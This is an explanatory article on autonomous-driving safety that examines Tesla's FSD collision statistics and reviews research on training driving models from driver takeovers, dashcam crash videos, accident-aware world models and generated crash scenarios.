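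Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, heavily criticised the previous year's report and thought nothing useful followed from it. One of his objections is that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that every new car has. Comparing FSD with new Teslas driven manually removes most of this problem and reduces FSD's advantage from nine times to three times. Tesla calls this comparison the most direct and statistically valid. But Musk's claim in December that FSD is seven times safer than "purely manually driven" cars matches the comparison with Teslas built before 2014.

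The definition of a crash also favours FSD in the comparison with the US average. Tesla counts its own collisions only when a restraint deploys, but its US average counts vehicles in crashes in which at least one car was towed, even if no airbag deployed. NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021. Applying that share to the 2024 rate of vehicles in police-reported crashes gives about one vehicle in an airbag-deployment crash per 1.7 million miles, which would reduce FSD's advantage to less than a factor of four.

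This is only a rough correction. Tesla also counts restraints other than airbags, which makes the correction too large, but not every vehicle in such a crash has an airbag deploy, which makes it too small. Tesla adds that many crashes are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported, so the true human rate is higher than the reported one.

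Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, whoever was at fault. Tesla says this window covers the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman replies that drivers can take much longer, and that NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. He also knows of several fatal crashes in which the car was too badly damaged to send Tesla any data.

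### Easier roads and a human at the wheel

Highways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, and drivers may use FSD more on highways. In the edition Koopman criticised, Tesla put the US average at one major collision per 1.5 million highway miles and one per 505,000 other miles. At those rates, a system exactly as safe as people on each type of road would have 25% fewer collisions per mile overall if it did 60% of its driving on highways and people did 30%. Road mix alone is therefore unlikely to explain a ninefold difference in collision rates, but it could explain a fair part of a threefold difference.

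Tesla has answered this objection with separate figures for each type of road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, reports that the major collision rate with FSD was 69% lower than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features on arterial roads, 50% lower on urban collector roads and 40% lower on local streets. The advantage was smallest on local streets, where the manual rate was about 1.7 times the rate with FSD.

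Tesla acknowledges that these comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that they don't establish what caused the difference. This matters because drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Koopman also cites reports that it turns off in sun glare, so the human drives that dangerous stretch and it counts toward the manual statistics.

The most serious objection to using these figures to judge unsupervised driving is that they measure FSD and a human driver together. The published collision rates don't show how many collisions the drivers prevent. If drivers prevent nine out of ten major collisions that FSD would otherwise have, FSD alone would have one every 600,000 miles, slightly worse than Tesla's estimate for the average American. If they prevent half, FSD alone would have one every 3 million miles and would still be safer than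 a manually driven Tesla.

In the dossier, Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rate, and argues that FSD shouldn't be judged by its manoeuvres alone. That is a reasonable defence of a supervised product, but it also means that the collision rate can't show whether FSD is ready to drive unsupervised.

Data on how often drivers step in would help, but as of January 2025, Tesla had never released its own, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing*. Volunteers' records at that time showed 724 miles between critical interventions on highways and 40 miles in cities. Two major versions have followed. Tesla says that version 15, which it began releasing in November 2026, reduced the rate of critical interventions by a factor of 25, but it has not said what counts as critical or what it compared the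 new version with.

### What a large fleet is good for

A large fleet encounters rare events quickly. In November 2026, Tesla's customers were driving more than 40 million miles a day with FSD. An event that happens once in ten million miles would occur about four times a day in this fleet. A thousand test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would encounter one every 100 days on average.

Such events are also hard to stage, because every vehicle has to be in the right place at the right speed. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) shows a car losing control on a slippery highway ahead of a Tesla. FSD began braking while the car was still moving away from the Tesla's lane, before it hit a barrier and bounced back. Elluswamy credits the early braking to training on many rare cases. However, Tesla chose this example, and one success doesn't show how often FSD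 would fail in similar situations.

The fleet also lets Tesla measure collision rates faster. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes 96 collisions, or about 580 million miles at one major collision per 6 million miles. The fleet drives that far in about two weeks, so Tesla can soon tell whether a new version has made supervised driving much worse. A company with a thousand test cars would need 16 years to drive the same distance.

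None of this shows that ten billion miles is a threshold. Musk wrote that the data was needed but didn't say it would be enough, so the 8 billion miles since May don't refute him. Other evidence suggests that that much data isn't needed. Waymo's taxis, which work without a human driver, had covered just over 200 million autonomous miles by December 2026, about a fiftieth of Musk's figure, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla also had taxis without safety drivers in Austin in early 2026, before its counter reached ten billion.

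Musk's supporters can reply that Waymo drives only in chosen cities, with detailed maps and more sensors, whereas Tesla wants its cars to drive almost anywhere using cameras. CleanTechnica notes that Waymo has also driven more than 20 billion miles in simulation, so it too has relied on large amounts of experience. The number of road miles a developer needs may therefore depend heavily on where the car will drive and on the maps, sensors and simulation the developer uses.

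More data may not fix some failures. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Thirumalai argues that better AI can't fully make up for inadequate sensing. Waymo found that its cars saw far better with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) together than with any of them removed. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but if low sun hides a pedestrian from the cameras, a billion more miles recorded with the same cameras may not help much.

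The scaling studies also found diminishing returns from more miles of the same kind, so variety may matter more than distance. Elluswamy says that Tesla first released FSD in China without any Chinese training data, and presents this as evidence that the model had learned driving in general. Chinese drivers were supervising it, so the release doesn't establish how safe it was, but the model evidently didn't need separate training data for each new country.

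In the release notes quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla attributes version 15's 25-fold improvement to a new image-processing network trained on millions of internet videos. This also suggests that the improvement came from something other than more miles of driving.

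## Learning from the moments when a driver takes over

A takeover is the moment when a human driver takes control from the automated system. Recordings of takeovers are among the most useful that a supervised fleet collects, because they show situations that the model may have handled badly and what a person did instead. In *Improving While Deployed*, researchers post-trained an end-to-end model on 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covers the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after it, so the set is at most 186 hours long.

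The model then drove through simulated versions of other takeovers. Its success rate was 70.87% before post-training and 81.60% afterwards. A version that only copied the recorded driving reached 75.30%.

### Why copying the driver is not enough

Drivers often take over after the trouble has started, so takeovers, like near-crash recordings, may show only how the driver recovered. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers towards a tree. If the supervisor takes control just before the impact, the robot may not learn to stay on its path.

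They assume that a supervisor adds up the model's errors c over the last w steps and takes over when the total passes a threshold α:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_w > α

An attentive supervisor has a low threshold for taking over. Suppose the model makes an error of 0.1 at every step, and the errors add up. A supervisor with a threshold of 0.5 takes over after about five steps, and one with a threshold of 2 after about twenty. During the extra fifteen steps, nobody shows the model what it should have done. In the simulated tests, the human supervisor sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. Models learned less from delayed takeovers than from prompt ones.

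Late takeovers are a particular problem for models that plan several seconds ahead, such as the one in *Improving While Deployed*, which plans six seconds at a time. If the driver takes over four seconds into a recorded stretch, the path the model is trained to copy contains four seconds of its own driving followed by two seconds of the driver's correction. Through behaviour cloning, the model then learns to get into the same trouble and swerve out of it. A late correction also has to be sharper than an early one, so the model may learn to brake or steer more abruptly than necessary.

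In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,843 robotaxi takeovers in Beijing and Guangzhou, rebuilt some of them in simulation and retrained a model there by reinforcement learning. They tested how much it matters where in the simulated event the training starts. The model hardly improved when training started at the moment of takeover, but improved much more when it started at the moment another road user first did something unexpected, such as a pedestrian speeding up instead of giving way. Starting even earlier did not always help.

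The retrained model collided in 0% of tests in one kind of scene and 6% in another, compared with 45% and 42% for a model trained by replaying the recordings. But the retrained model got stuck in 18% and 13% of the tests, which the other model never did, so some of its safety came from excessive caution.

Some takeovers teach the system nothing about safety, because drivers may intervene out of habit or because the car is about to miss a turn. In *Improving While Deployed*, 35.8% of the takeovers concerned navigation, 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% obstacle avoidance. A system that copies an unnecessary takeover can learn to avoid a manoeuvre that was fine.

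### Turning late corrections into earlier ones

The researchers dealt with late and unnecessary takeovers by changing the path that the model learns to copy:

1. For each moment, build 134 candidate paths. These are the recorded path, five versions that start the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, the model's own 32 plans, and three randomly stretched or shortened copies of each plan.
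2. Train a second network, the scorer, to rate the candidates in the given scene.
3. In the six seconds before each takeover, replace the recorded path with the best candidate if its score is more than 0.1 higher. Keep the recorded path everywhere else.
4. Retrain the parts of the driving model that propose and select plans, using the new targets.

All of this happens offline, so the model does not have to drive during training. The scorer isn't needed in the car either.

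The scorer learns from two signals. The first trains it to give a high score to the candidate closest to the recorded path. This signal has full weight in normal driving and after the takeover, when the human is in control, but only a tenth of that in the six seconds before the takeover.

The second signal marks the recorded path as bad if a takeover follows within six seconds. Let r be the score of that path and m an average score of the alternatives that gives more weight to high scores. Training minimises

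log(1 + e^(r − m))

If the recorded path scores 2 points above the alternatives, this loss is 2.13. If it scores 2 points below them, the loss is 0.13. The scorer therefore learns that another path would probably have been better, without a label for which one. The researchers chose not to label the model's own plan as worse than the driver's path, because the car never completed the plan and nobody knows how it would have ended.

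An earlier correction is not always better. The road and the other road users stay where they were, so a turn that starts two seconds early can take the car over the kerb. The scorer has no explicit collision check, so it has to learn to reject such paths only from what people did in the recordings.

The threshold of 0.1 limited how often the scorer replaced the recorded targets. In the six seconds before takeovers, the scorer replaced about 34% of them. When the researchers removed both the threshold and the six-second limit, it replaced 78%, and the success rate fell by two percentage points.

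### How much safer the model became

The test used 596 scenes from takeovers that were not in the training data. A reconstruction technique called 4D Gaussian splatting turned the recordings into moving three-dimensional scenes, from which the simulator could generate camera images and laser scans for wherever the model drove. Other road users repeated their recorded movements. After excluding runs with hardware problems, the researchers compared all methods on the same 587 scenes:

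| Kind of scene | Scenes | Before | Copying takeovers | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle, with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All | 587 | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

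The full method reduced the number of failed scenes by 37%, from 171 to 108, while direct copying reduced it to 145. Direct copying failed in five more scenes than the original model when another vehicle cut in, and in one more when the car had to pass an obstacle, but differences this small could easily be chance.

The researchers did not report collisions separately. A run succeeded if automated checks found a valid planned path and no collisions with road users, obstacles or kerbs. Most failures were probably collisions, but touching a kerb counted the same as hitting a pedestrian. The checks they describe don't include the car's progress, so a model could also have raised its success rate by stopping more often.

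In one scene, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path. The original model braked at no more than about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. The retrained model started braking earlier, reached 3.8 metres per second squared, and nearly stopped before driving on. The method was meant to teach this kind of earlier reaction, but this is a single example that the researchers picked.

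The size of the improvement depends heavily on the settings. With corrections shifted by at most 1.5 seconds, the success rate was 75.9%, about the same as with direct copying. Adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5%. The longer shifts may have helped because drivers react about two seconds too late. However, the researchers compared the settings on the same scenes they used to test the final methods, and they reported only one result for each setting, so the improvement may be smaller on new scenes.

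The original model passed 71% of the scenes without help, even though a driver had taken over in every one of them. Many of those takeovers probably didn't prevent a collision, which fits the large share of navigation problems. Some dangers may also have disappeared in the reconstruction.

### Preferring the driver's action to the model's

Another way to use a takeover is to treat it as a comparison, in which the driver's action a⁺ was better than the model's action a⁻. This is called preference learning. In its simplest form, training maximises the logarithm of

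p(a⁺) / (p(a⁺) + p(a⁻))

where p is the probability the model gives each action. Suppose it gives braking 10% and driving on 60%. The ratio is 0.14. If training changes these to 40% and 30%, the ratio rises to 0.57. Imitation also raises the probability of braking, but it has no term that specifically lowers the probability of the mistake.

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with preference learning in CARLA, a driving simulator. A rule-based program with perfect knowledge of the traffic took over whenever the model seemed about to collide or its steering differed greatly from the program's. After one round of training, the success rate, meaning the share of routes finished in time without a violation, rose from 25.4% to 29.8% with imitation, 33.2% with preference learning and 34.9% with both. Repeating the process raised it to 40.8%, but the gains stopped after the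 fourth round. Each round used about 6,000 to 8,600 new examples.

A comparison at the moment of takeover still comes late. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) showed the human supervisor where the car was heading, so that the supervisor could intervene before the danger was close. They also applied the preference for the supervisor's action to the situations the car would have reached next. For example, if the supervisor steers left to avoid a parked van, the model learns to prefer steering left in the next few predicted positions too. Extending the preference too far ahead creates wrong labels, because steering left may no longer be right when the van is a metre away, but not extending it far enough leaves out the most dangerous situations.

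### Warnings in words and failures in simulation

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to avoid collisions earlier by training it to produce warnings. Their model, TakeVLA, starts from SimLingo, which produces a short sentence describing what it should do before it plans a path. In CARLA, a rule-based expert takes over when, for instance, a collision is less than a second away at the current speed. The expert provides no path for the second before the takeover, but the reason for the takeover is known, so the model learns to produce a warning during that second, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision. Because SimLingo has already learned to drive in line with the sentences it produces, the warning should make the model brake sooner.

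TakeVLA is then trained by reinforcement learning in two-second reconstructions of the takeovers. The reward falls by the car's distance from the expert's path, and by another 30 points whenever the car overlaps with another road user. After three rounds, each with about 50,000 new examples, the success rate on 220 test routes had risen from 64.8% to 73.7%, and the average time to collision with road users ahead had risen from 7.2 to 8.1 seconds.

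The warnings seem to have contributed little to the success rate. In the first round, copying the expert after takeovers raised the rate to 68.5%, and adding the warnings and the reinforcement learning raised it only to 68.8%. The warnings increased the average time to collision by almost half a second. But that average includes vehicles up to 100 metres away, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the car had fewer close calls.

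*RoG-DAgger* also starts from SimLingo but gives it a specific path to copy for the moments before each failure. In one set of drives, the model drives until it crashes or breaks a rule. For each moment in the two seconds before a crash, a rule-based expert works out a path and speed that would have avoided it. The method resembles DAgger, which labels a model's own mistakes, but its labels concentrate on the approach to a failure and the recovery from it.

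The standard expert program mainly responds to danger by braking along its planned route. About 30% of its plans in the two seconds before a crash would still have led to a collision, rising to 43% in the last second. The researchers therefore let the expert move the path sideways by up to three metres, and slow down instead of stopping in junctions. They also hid from the expert any vehicles that the model's camera could not see, since the model can't learn to react to them.

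In a second set of drives, the expert takes over near the point of no return, the last moment when it can still avoid the collision. Taking over earlier would keep the model out of the dangerous situations it needs to learn from, and taking over later would be too late to show it how to avoid the crash.

With about 51,000 examples, RoG-DAgger raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.3% to 73.5% on the same 220 routes. Without the examples from before the takeover, the success rate reached only 68.0%. This is the clearest evidence here that a system learns little about avoidance from copying rescues alone. On a separate set of tests covering unfamiliar situations, such as a completely blocked road, the success rate rose from 55% to 66%.

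These results come from simulation, with an expert that never gets distracted. Neither project reported a separate collision rate after training, and other failures, such as running out of time, also lower their success rates.

### Dangers that takeovers leave out

Drivers take over when something worries them, so takeover data, like Tesla's comparisons between driver and model, leaves out dangers that neither the driver nor the model notices. *Improving While Deployed* treats driving without a takeover as a good example, so the scorer could learn to rate a near miss as good if nobody saw the cyclist. The test also leaves out such dangers, because all its scenes come from takeovers.

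Useful takeovers also become rarer as the model improves. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 kilometres per takeover for automated vehicles in the United States. At that rate, collecting 11,162 takeovers would take about 525 million kilometres of driving. A fleet as large as Tesla's could cover that distance in little more than a week, but a thousand test cars each driving 160 kilometres a day would need nine years.

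As the model improves, the remaining takeovers may also become less informative. Suppose drivers intervene unnecessarily once every 1,000 kilometres and for good reason once every 100. About 9% of takeovers are then unnecessary. If the model improves until drivers have good reason to intervene only once every 10,000 kilometres, and they still intervene unnecessarily as often as before, about 91% are unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues add that supervisors may react later as they come to trust the system, so even the necessary takeovers could become less useful for training.

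Letting the model fail in simulation avoids this dependence on an attentive driver and can expose dangers that a driver would have missed, but only if the simulator contains them. RoG-DAgger's model still braked too late and hit a wall across the road, an obstacle that never appeared in its training.

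## Training on recorded crashes: dashcam videos and accident records

Crash recordings can include dangers missing from takeover data, because a camera records even when nobody notices anything wrong. But the recorded driver failed to avoid the crash, so a model can't simply copy what the driver did. Three projects from 2026 add different information to crash records. One trains a network to recognise that a collision is coming, another trains a world model to predict how collisions unfold, and the third uses the records to create new dangerous scenes.

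### Recognising a collision before it happens

BADAS is a collision predictor from Nexar, a company whose dashcams film the road ahead from customers' cars. It uses the last two seconds of video to estimate the probability that the filming car is about to have a collision. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues trained version 2.0 on 178,500 labelled videos (*Beyond the Beep*, 2026).

Raw dashcam videos come without labels for the type or time of the event, so professional annotators sorted the videos into seven categories: collision, near-collision, hard braking, normal driving, intersection, passing or overtaking, and other. They also noted when the event happened, its direction and whether another road user was involved. Collisions and near-collisions both count as positive examples.

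*Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) explains how Nexar set the event and alert times in an earlier, public set of 1,500 videos. Ten people marked when the event happened and when an attentive person could first have seen it coming. The event time is the median of the ten answers. The alert time is the second latest, so that a few very nervous annotators can't make it earlier. The alert time was on average 1.6 seconds before the event, and never more than 4.5 seconds before it.

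Researchers use these times to turn a video into training examples. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) found in *BADAS* that treating the last 1.5 seconds before the event as dangerous gave the first version of the predictor the best balance between detecting collisions and avoiding false alarms. With two seconds, the model detected slightly more collisions, but a larger share of its alarms were false.

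For each short clip, let y be 1 if a collision or near-collision is about to follow and 0 if not, and let p be the probability the model gives. Training minimises

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

If a collision follows, the loss is 0.11 when the model's predicted probability of a collision was 90% and 2.3 when it was 10%. The formula doesn't include the driver's steering or braking, so the model doesn't learn to copy them.

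Crash labels have to refer to the car that is filming, but many labels in older accident datasets don't. Goldshmidt and colleagues reviewed three of these datasets and found that between 40% and 92% of the accidents involved only other vehicles. A model trained on those videos might raise an alarm for a crash two lanes away.

A clip's timing can also give away the answer. In DAD, one of the older datasets, the accident always falls in the last ten frames, according to *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026). To prevent such shortcuts in their test, Moura and colleagues gave harmless videos made-up event times and cut them the same way as the dangerous ones.

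### Learning from false alarms

BADAS-2.0 had more than four times as many labelled videos as the first version, but only a fifth more collisions and near-collisions:

| | BADAS-1.0 | BADAS-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and near-collisions in training | 20,000 | 24,100 |
| Negative videos | 20,000 | 119,500 |
| Hard-braking events | – | 34,900 |
| Average precision, main test | 0.925 | 0.940 |
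| False alarms, main test | 10.9% | 4.6% |
| Events detected in advance, rare situations | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Average warning, rare situations | 1.43 seconds | 1.31 seconds |

The team found the new videos by running BADAS-1.0 on millions of unlabelled drives and having people check the recordings it rated as risky. Recordings that the model had wrongly rated as risky with high confidence became negative examples. The team also searched Nexar's archive for situations missing from the first dataset, such as animals crossing, snow and junctions at night.

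About 88% of the resulting data was negative, a ratio of about seven to one. A model could be right 88% of the time on such data by never predicting a collision, so training used two negative clips for every positive one. Reaching that ratio requires drawing each positive clip about 3.7 times as often as each negative one.

The main test has 1,344 clips, half of them harmless. The dangerous clips end 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds before the event. Average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when the model ranks dangerous clips above harmless ones, improved only a little. False alarms improved more clearly, falling from about 73 of the 672 harmless clips to about 31. This is consistent with the additional training videos, most of which showed driving that looked dangerous but ended well. The new version also has a component that predicts the scene one second ahead, so the data may not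 explain the whole improvement.

A false alarm in 4.6% of two-second clips would mean about 80 false alarms an hour. Ordinary driving should produce far fewer, because even the harmless clips are unusually eventful. Nexar's cameras save a video when they register hard braking or sudden acceleration. Goldshmidt and colleagues did not report how many false alarms occur in an hour of ordinary driving, the figure that would matter most to a driver.

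The second test covers rare situations, with 888 nine-second clips in ten groups: animals, pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, junctions, overtaking, roadside infrastructure, fog, rain and snow. In the dangerous clips, the event happens at the six-second mark. BADAS-2.0 detected 91.3% of the events in advance. For events with animals, it detected only 78.9%, and its average warning was only 0.84 seconds. Some animals run into the road with almost no warning, so a better model could close only part of this gap. The model detected every event in fog, but judging by the published percentages, there were only about 14 of them.

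The average warning was shorter in the new version, probably because it also detects collisions that develop late. A long warning can mean that a predictor raised the alarm before any danger was visible. On Nexar's test clips, which last about ten seconds, two older predictors gave average warnings of more than nine seconds, so they had evidently done this. Annotators certified in defensive driving said they would have acted a median of 1.7 seconds before impact.

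Labelled accidents were not enough to train a small version of the model, which has 22 million parameters and is meant for cheap hardware in cars. With labels alone, its average precision on the rare situations was 0.69. It reached 0.97 when it first learned to predict hidden parts of the scene in 2.25 million unlabelled dashcam videos, more than 90 for each labelled collision or near-collision.

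### From a warning to an action

A warning of 1.31 seconds can be enough to avoid a crash, but only if the car responds correctly. At 50 km/h, a car 1.31 seconds from a stationary vehicle is about 18 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 14 metres to stop, so an automated car that starts braking within 0.3 seconds stops in time. A person who needs a second to react hits the vehicle at about 41 km/h. At 100 km/h with the same warning, a car that brakes immediately still hits the vehicle at 58 km/h, and steering may be the only way to avoid a crash.

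BADAS-2.0 outputs only the probability of a collision, not what the driver should do about it. Goldshmidt and colleagues list this among its limitations and suggest that a future version could also predict a path to safety.

One study trained a vision-language model on 6,862 images of dangerous moments, each with a short description and a recommended action. The model's recommendation matched the human one exactly in 43.6% of test cases, up from 12.2% before training. Exact matching is a strict test, since "brake now" and "brake immediately" count as different answers. But a recommendation of two to four words is much less than a driving model needs, and nobody tested whether following it would have prevented the collision.

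BADAS also can't compare two possible actions, because it has no input for what the car might do next. The collision critic in CorrectionPlanner rates each proposed movement. A predictor trained on crash videos would need the same kind of input to compare braking with steering.

### World models that can't predict a crash

World models take the current scene and a path for the car, and predict what will happen if the car follows it. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examined whether such models can predict a crash.

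In one study, researchers took 100 dashcam videos that ended in a collision involving the filming car. They gave two published world models, Vista and GEM, a single frame from shortly before each crash and the path the car actually took, and each model generated a video of what came next. Even when the frame was from half a second before impact, Vista's video showed a collision in only 9% of the scenes and GEM's in 12%.

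The generated videos avoided the crash in several ways. Most often, the filming car slowed, stopped or left the path the researchers had specified. In other videos, the vehicle ahead kept pace with the car, or the scene stopped changing. Some road users swerved away or vanished, including a van in a Vista video that was about to cross the car's path.

The study attributes this to survivorship bias, the error of learning only from cases that passed some selection. Ordinary driving datasets contain dangerous moments, but nearly all of them end safely. A world model trained on these recordings learns to predict a narrow escape when a van pulls out.

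### Adding accident videos to a world model

The researchers trained their own model on a mixture of ordinary driving and accidents. The ordinary driving came from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, and the accidents from a collection of dashcam videos called MM-AU. The nuScenes recordings include the car's exact path and the positions of other road users. An accident video from the internet comes with neither, so the researchers had to prepare the videos first:

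1. Remove videos that are too short, of poor quality or without the necessary labels.
2. Cut a clip of about four seconds around the crash and, if the video starts early enough, another from before the danger began.
3. Estimate the car's path from the images, using networks that judge distance and camera movement.
4. Add boxes around the other road users, which an earlier project had already drawn.

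This left 6,194 crash clips, less than seven hours of video. With 1,745 uneventful clips from the same collection and 7,700 from nuScenes, the training set came to about 17 hours. Most clips showed the car driving straight or standing still, so the researchers repeated the clips with turns five times. Crash clips then made up 41% of the training examples.

The model learns by removing noise. Training adds random noise to a real clip, and the network has to recover the original. The usual loss adds up the squared errors over the whole picture, so the road, buildings and sky dominate it. A pedestrian may cover 1% of the picture and decide whether there is an accident. The researchers therefore gave each part of the picture the weight

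W = 1 + A

where A is zero outside the boxes around road users and positive inside them. The less of the picture the boxes cover, the more extra weight each part inside them gets. Everything else keeps a weight of one, so the model still has to learn what roads and buildings look like.

Given the frame from half a second before impact, the new model predicted a collision in 86% of the 100 scenes. It wrongly predicted a collision in 8% of uneventful clips from the accident collection and in at most 1% of those from nuScenes. The 8% rate shows that the model did not simply predict a crash whenever it saw dashcam footage like that in the accident collection.

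But this test leaves out the hardest cases. The uneventful clips came from before the danger began, when the vehicles were usually still far apart. A model that wrongly predicted a collision in every near-crash could still have done well on these clips.

The recorded path may also have helped the new model. The input included four positions of the car, from about 0.8 to 3.3 seconds after the starting frame. In the half-second test, all four came after the impact, when a car has often stopped abruptly or changed direction. Vista and GEM received the same positions, but only the new model had trained on thousands of crashes in which such a path followed a collision. Part of the 86% could therefore come from recognising the path of a car that has already crashed.

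The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the accident videos and the new loss. The researchers tested a version without the extra weights, but only on how closely road users followed movements specified in advance. With the weights, road users followed these movements more closely, especially pedestrians. To measure the effect of the accident videos, the researchers would have needed to train the same model without them.

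### Choosing between two predicted futures

The researchers then used the world model to choose between two paths. It generates a video for each, a detector locates the other road users in the video, and a formula scores the result:

R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

All four quantities lie between 0 and 1. S is 1 if the car keeps at least half a metre from everyone. If it comes closer after t seconds, S drops to t/8, so a predicted near-contact after two seconds cuts the whole score to a quarter. The sooner the car comes within a metre of somebody, the lower T is. C measures comfort. P normally rewards progress, but it rewards slowing down if the model predicts that carrying on as before would be dangerous.

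The first test used 200 scenes from NAVSIM in which two driving models had proposed different paths, one good and one bad. The paths chosen using Vista's videos scored 0.637 on average, and those chosen using the new model's videos scored 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959. These scores imply that the new model led to the right choice in roughly four out of five scenes and Vista in about three out of five, compared with half by chance. The candidate paths did not come from crashes, so the video models could not have inferred the outcome from them, as they might have from the recorded paths.

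For the second test, the researchers drove a Ford research van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart, which somebody pulled across its path. There were six trials, some with snow and some in which the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial the researchers picked five moments before the dummy began to cross and five while the driver was braking for it. At each moment, the world model had to help choose between driving on and braking, and the human driver's action counted as correct:

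| | Before the crossing | During the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| New model | 90% | 100% |

The new model made three errors, each time selecting braking slightly early, at the last moment before the dummy started to move. In one scene during a crossing, it scored braking at 0.98 and continuing to drive at 0.06. Vista scored braking at 0.59 and continuing to drive at 0.75, because the dummy stayed at a constant distance from the van in its video.

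The model never controlled the van. It took 23 seconds to generate each four-second video, so the van would have hit a real pedestrian long before the model finished comparing two paths. The van was moving at no more than about 14 km/h, and the 60 decisions came from only six approaches. The test shows that the model can apply what it learned from accident videos to a new camera and a simple danger. To show that it would prevent accidents, the researchers would need a much faster model that controlled the van.

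### Crash statistics in place of crash trajectories

A simulator needs each vehicle's position at every moment, which most crash records don't include. The US database of fatal crashes gains about 32,000 crashes a year, but its entries come from police reports and have no second-by-second data, as *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) notes. SHRP 2, a study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, has continuous measurements, but only about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes in 34.5 million miles.

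Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, concluded that too few crash records had complete trajectories to train a general crash generator. Their system, CrashSim, learns how traffic moves from ordinary driving in nuScenes, and uses crash records only to steer the result:

1. A vision-language model looks at an ordinary scene from above and picks a vehicle that could plausibly endanger the car. It also receives statistics on how common each type of crash is.
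2. The system searches a small library of reconstructed SHRP 2 crashes and near-crashes for one that resembles the situation.
3. It takes the other vehicle's movements from that event, in half-second steps, and applies them from the chosen vehicle's current position.
4. A generator trained on nuScenes produces movements for all the surrounding traffic. Extra terms push the chosen vehicle to follow the retrieved pattern, including when its driver notices the danger and when the driver reacts.

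The fourth step matters because earlier generators often made the other vehicle accelerate straight into the car, while real drivers usually try to avoid a crash, even when they fail. Emergency reactions took up 32% of the sequence in the real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's scenes, and 12% in a version that did not retrieve real crashes.

The mix of crash types was also fairly realistic. When the crashes were sorted into five broad categories, about 9% of the generated scenes would have had to change category to match the real mix, compared with 28% without the vision-language model. Lane-change crashes were still too common, because the generator can only build on scenes from nuScenes, which contains many vehicles in adjacent lanes.

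With this method, Peng and colleagues made nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. They used it to test five planners, programs that choose the car's path from a description of the scene. Two planners mainly followed hand-written rules, and three had learned from data. One of those three was an imitation planner, for which Peng and colleagues cite ChauffeurNet.

On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst of the five planners were only 0.08 apart in ordinary nuScenes traffic, but 0.58 apart in nuCrash. The learned planners mostly had more severe collisions, while the rule-based ones drove less smoothly or failed to finish the route. The imitation planner often braked too late, or not at all, when the vehicle ahead slowed down, as we would expect from a model that has learned mainly from uneventful driving.

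The result is useful for testing, but it doesn't show that nuCrash can make a planner safer. A language model examined the imitation planner's failures and recommended more training examples in which the vehicle ahead brakes, but nobody retrained the planner to check this advice. Peng and colleagues leave training on nuCrash to future work, and warn that such training must not make planners worse in normal traffic.

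The scenes are also limited as training material because Peng and colleagues built each one around the path the car took in the original recording and used the same fixed set for all five planners. If a planner drives more slowly than the recorded car did, the dangerous vehicle may pass harmlessly in front of it. Peng and colleagues list more reactive traffic as one of the next improvements.

### What crash records leave out

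A crash record doesn't show what would have prevented the crash, so somebody has to work that out. This is fairly easy if the obstacle doesn't move. Suppose a car travelling at 72 km/h starts braking 20 metres before a stationary lorry. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 29 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 39 km/h. If the driver had braked half a second earlier, the car would have had ten more metres and would just have stopped in time.

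If the obstacle is another moving vehicle, its driver might have reacted to the earlier braking in a way the recording can't show. A developer can predict that reaction only with a model of how people behave in emergencies. That model also needs crash data, which is why CrashSim gets its emergency reactions from a small library.

Many recordings also start too late to show much of the normal driving before the danger began, which may be when a careful driver would have slowed down. The Wisconsin researchers cut an uneventful clip from an accident video only if it had about four seconds of footage before the danger began, and only 28% of their 6,194 training videos had that much.

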